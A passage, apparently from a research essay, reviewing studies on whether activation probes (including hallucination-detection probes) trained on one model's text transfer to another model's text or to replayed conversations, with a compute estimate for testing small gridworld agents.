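Results for language models are mixed. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations in five models' answers. When a model's probe was tested on text from another model, its AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on the model's own text. For Mistral-Small-24B, training the probe on Llama-3.1-8B's text instead of Mistral's own changed the AUC by at most 0.02. But these probes came with small trainable additions to the model's layers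 that could change the activations, so a plain linear probe might transfer less well. *HACK* (2025) found that a probe trained on a general dataset was worse at detecting a model's own hallucinations than one trained on data made for that model.

Lampinen and colleagues also compared a replayed script with a live conversation. They repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing only what was needed to fit its answers, and the probe's margin changed in a similar way to the replay. For that question, a replay, which is easier to run, would have been enough to get the right answer.

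Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, found a larger difference. They prompted models to imagine the scene a caption described, and measured how closely the similarities between hidden states matched the similarities between the real images. As Qwen3-14B wrote, this match rose and fell in recognisable phases, such as when the model began to recall facts about the place in the caption. When another model, OLMo3-7B, processed the same text, the phases disappeared. Replaying another agent's text can therefore preserve what the text is about but lose how the activations develop over time. The text's quality matters as well as its authorship, since OLMo3's hidden states matched the images better on Qwen3's text than on its own.

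None of these studies runs all the designs on one agent. Allchin compares two sources of actions, Lambrechts and colleagues compare six levels of randomness, and the language-model studies compare a model's own text with other text. None adds a memory reset, a removed previous-action input or a restored snapshot to its comparison, so the invented accuracies in the corridor table have no measured counterparts.

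Testing small agents takes little compute. Allchin's probes needed at most 150 episodes at each of three lengths (16, 32 and 64 steps), or at most 16,800 steps per network. Six designs would take about 100,000 steps, roughly 30 seconds at the speeds assumed above for the gridworld agent. The hidden machines would be a poor choice because clamping and replay are equivalent in them. A wide corridor would work better because the agent's moves change what it sees.
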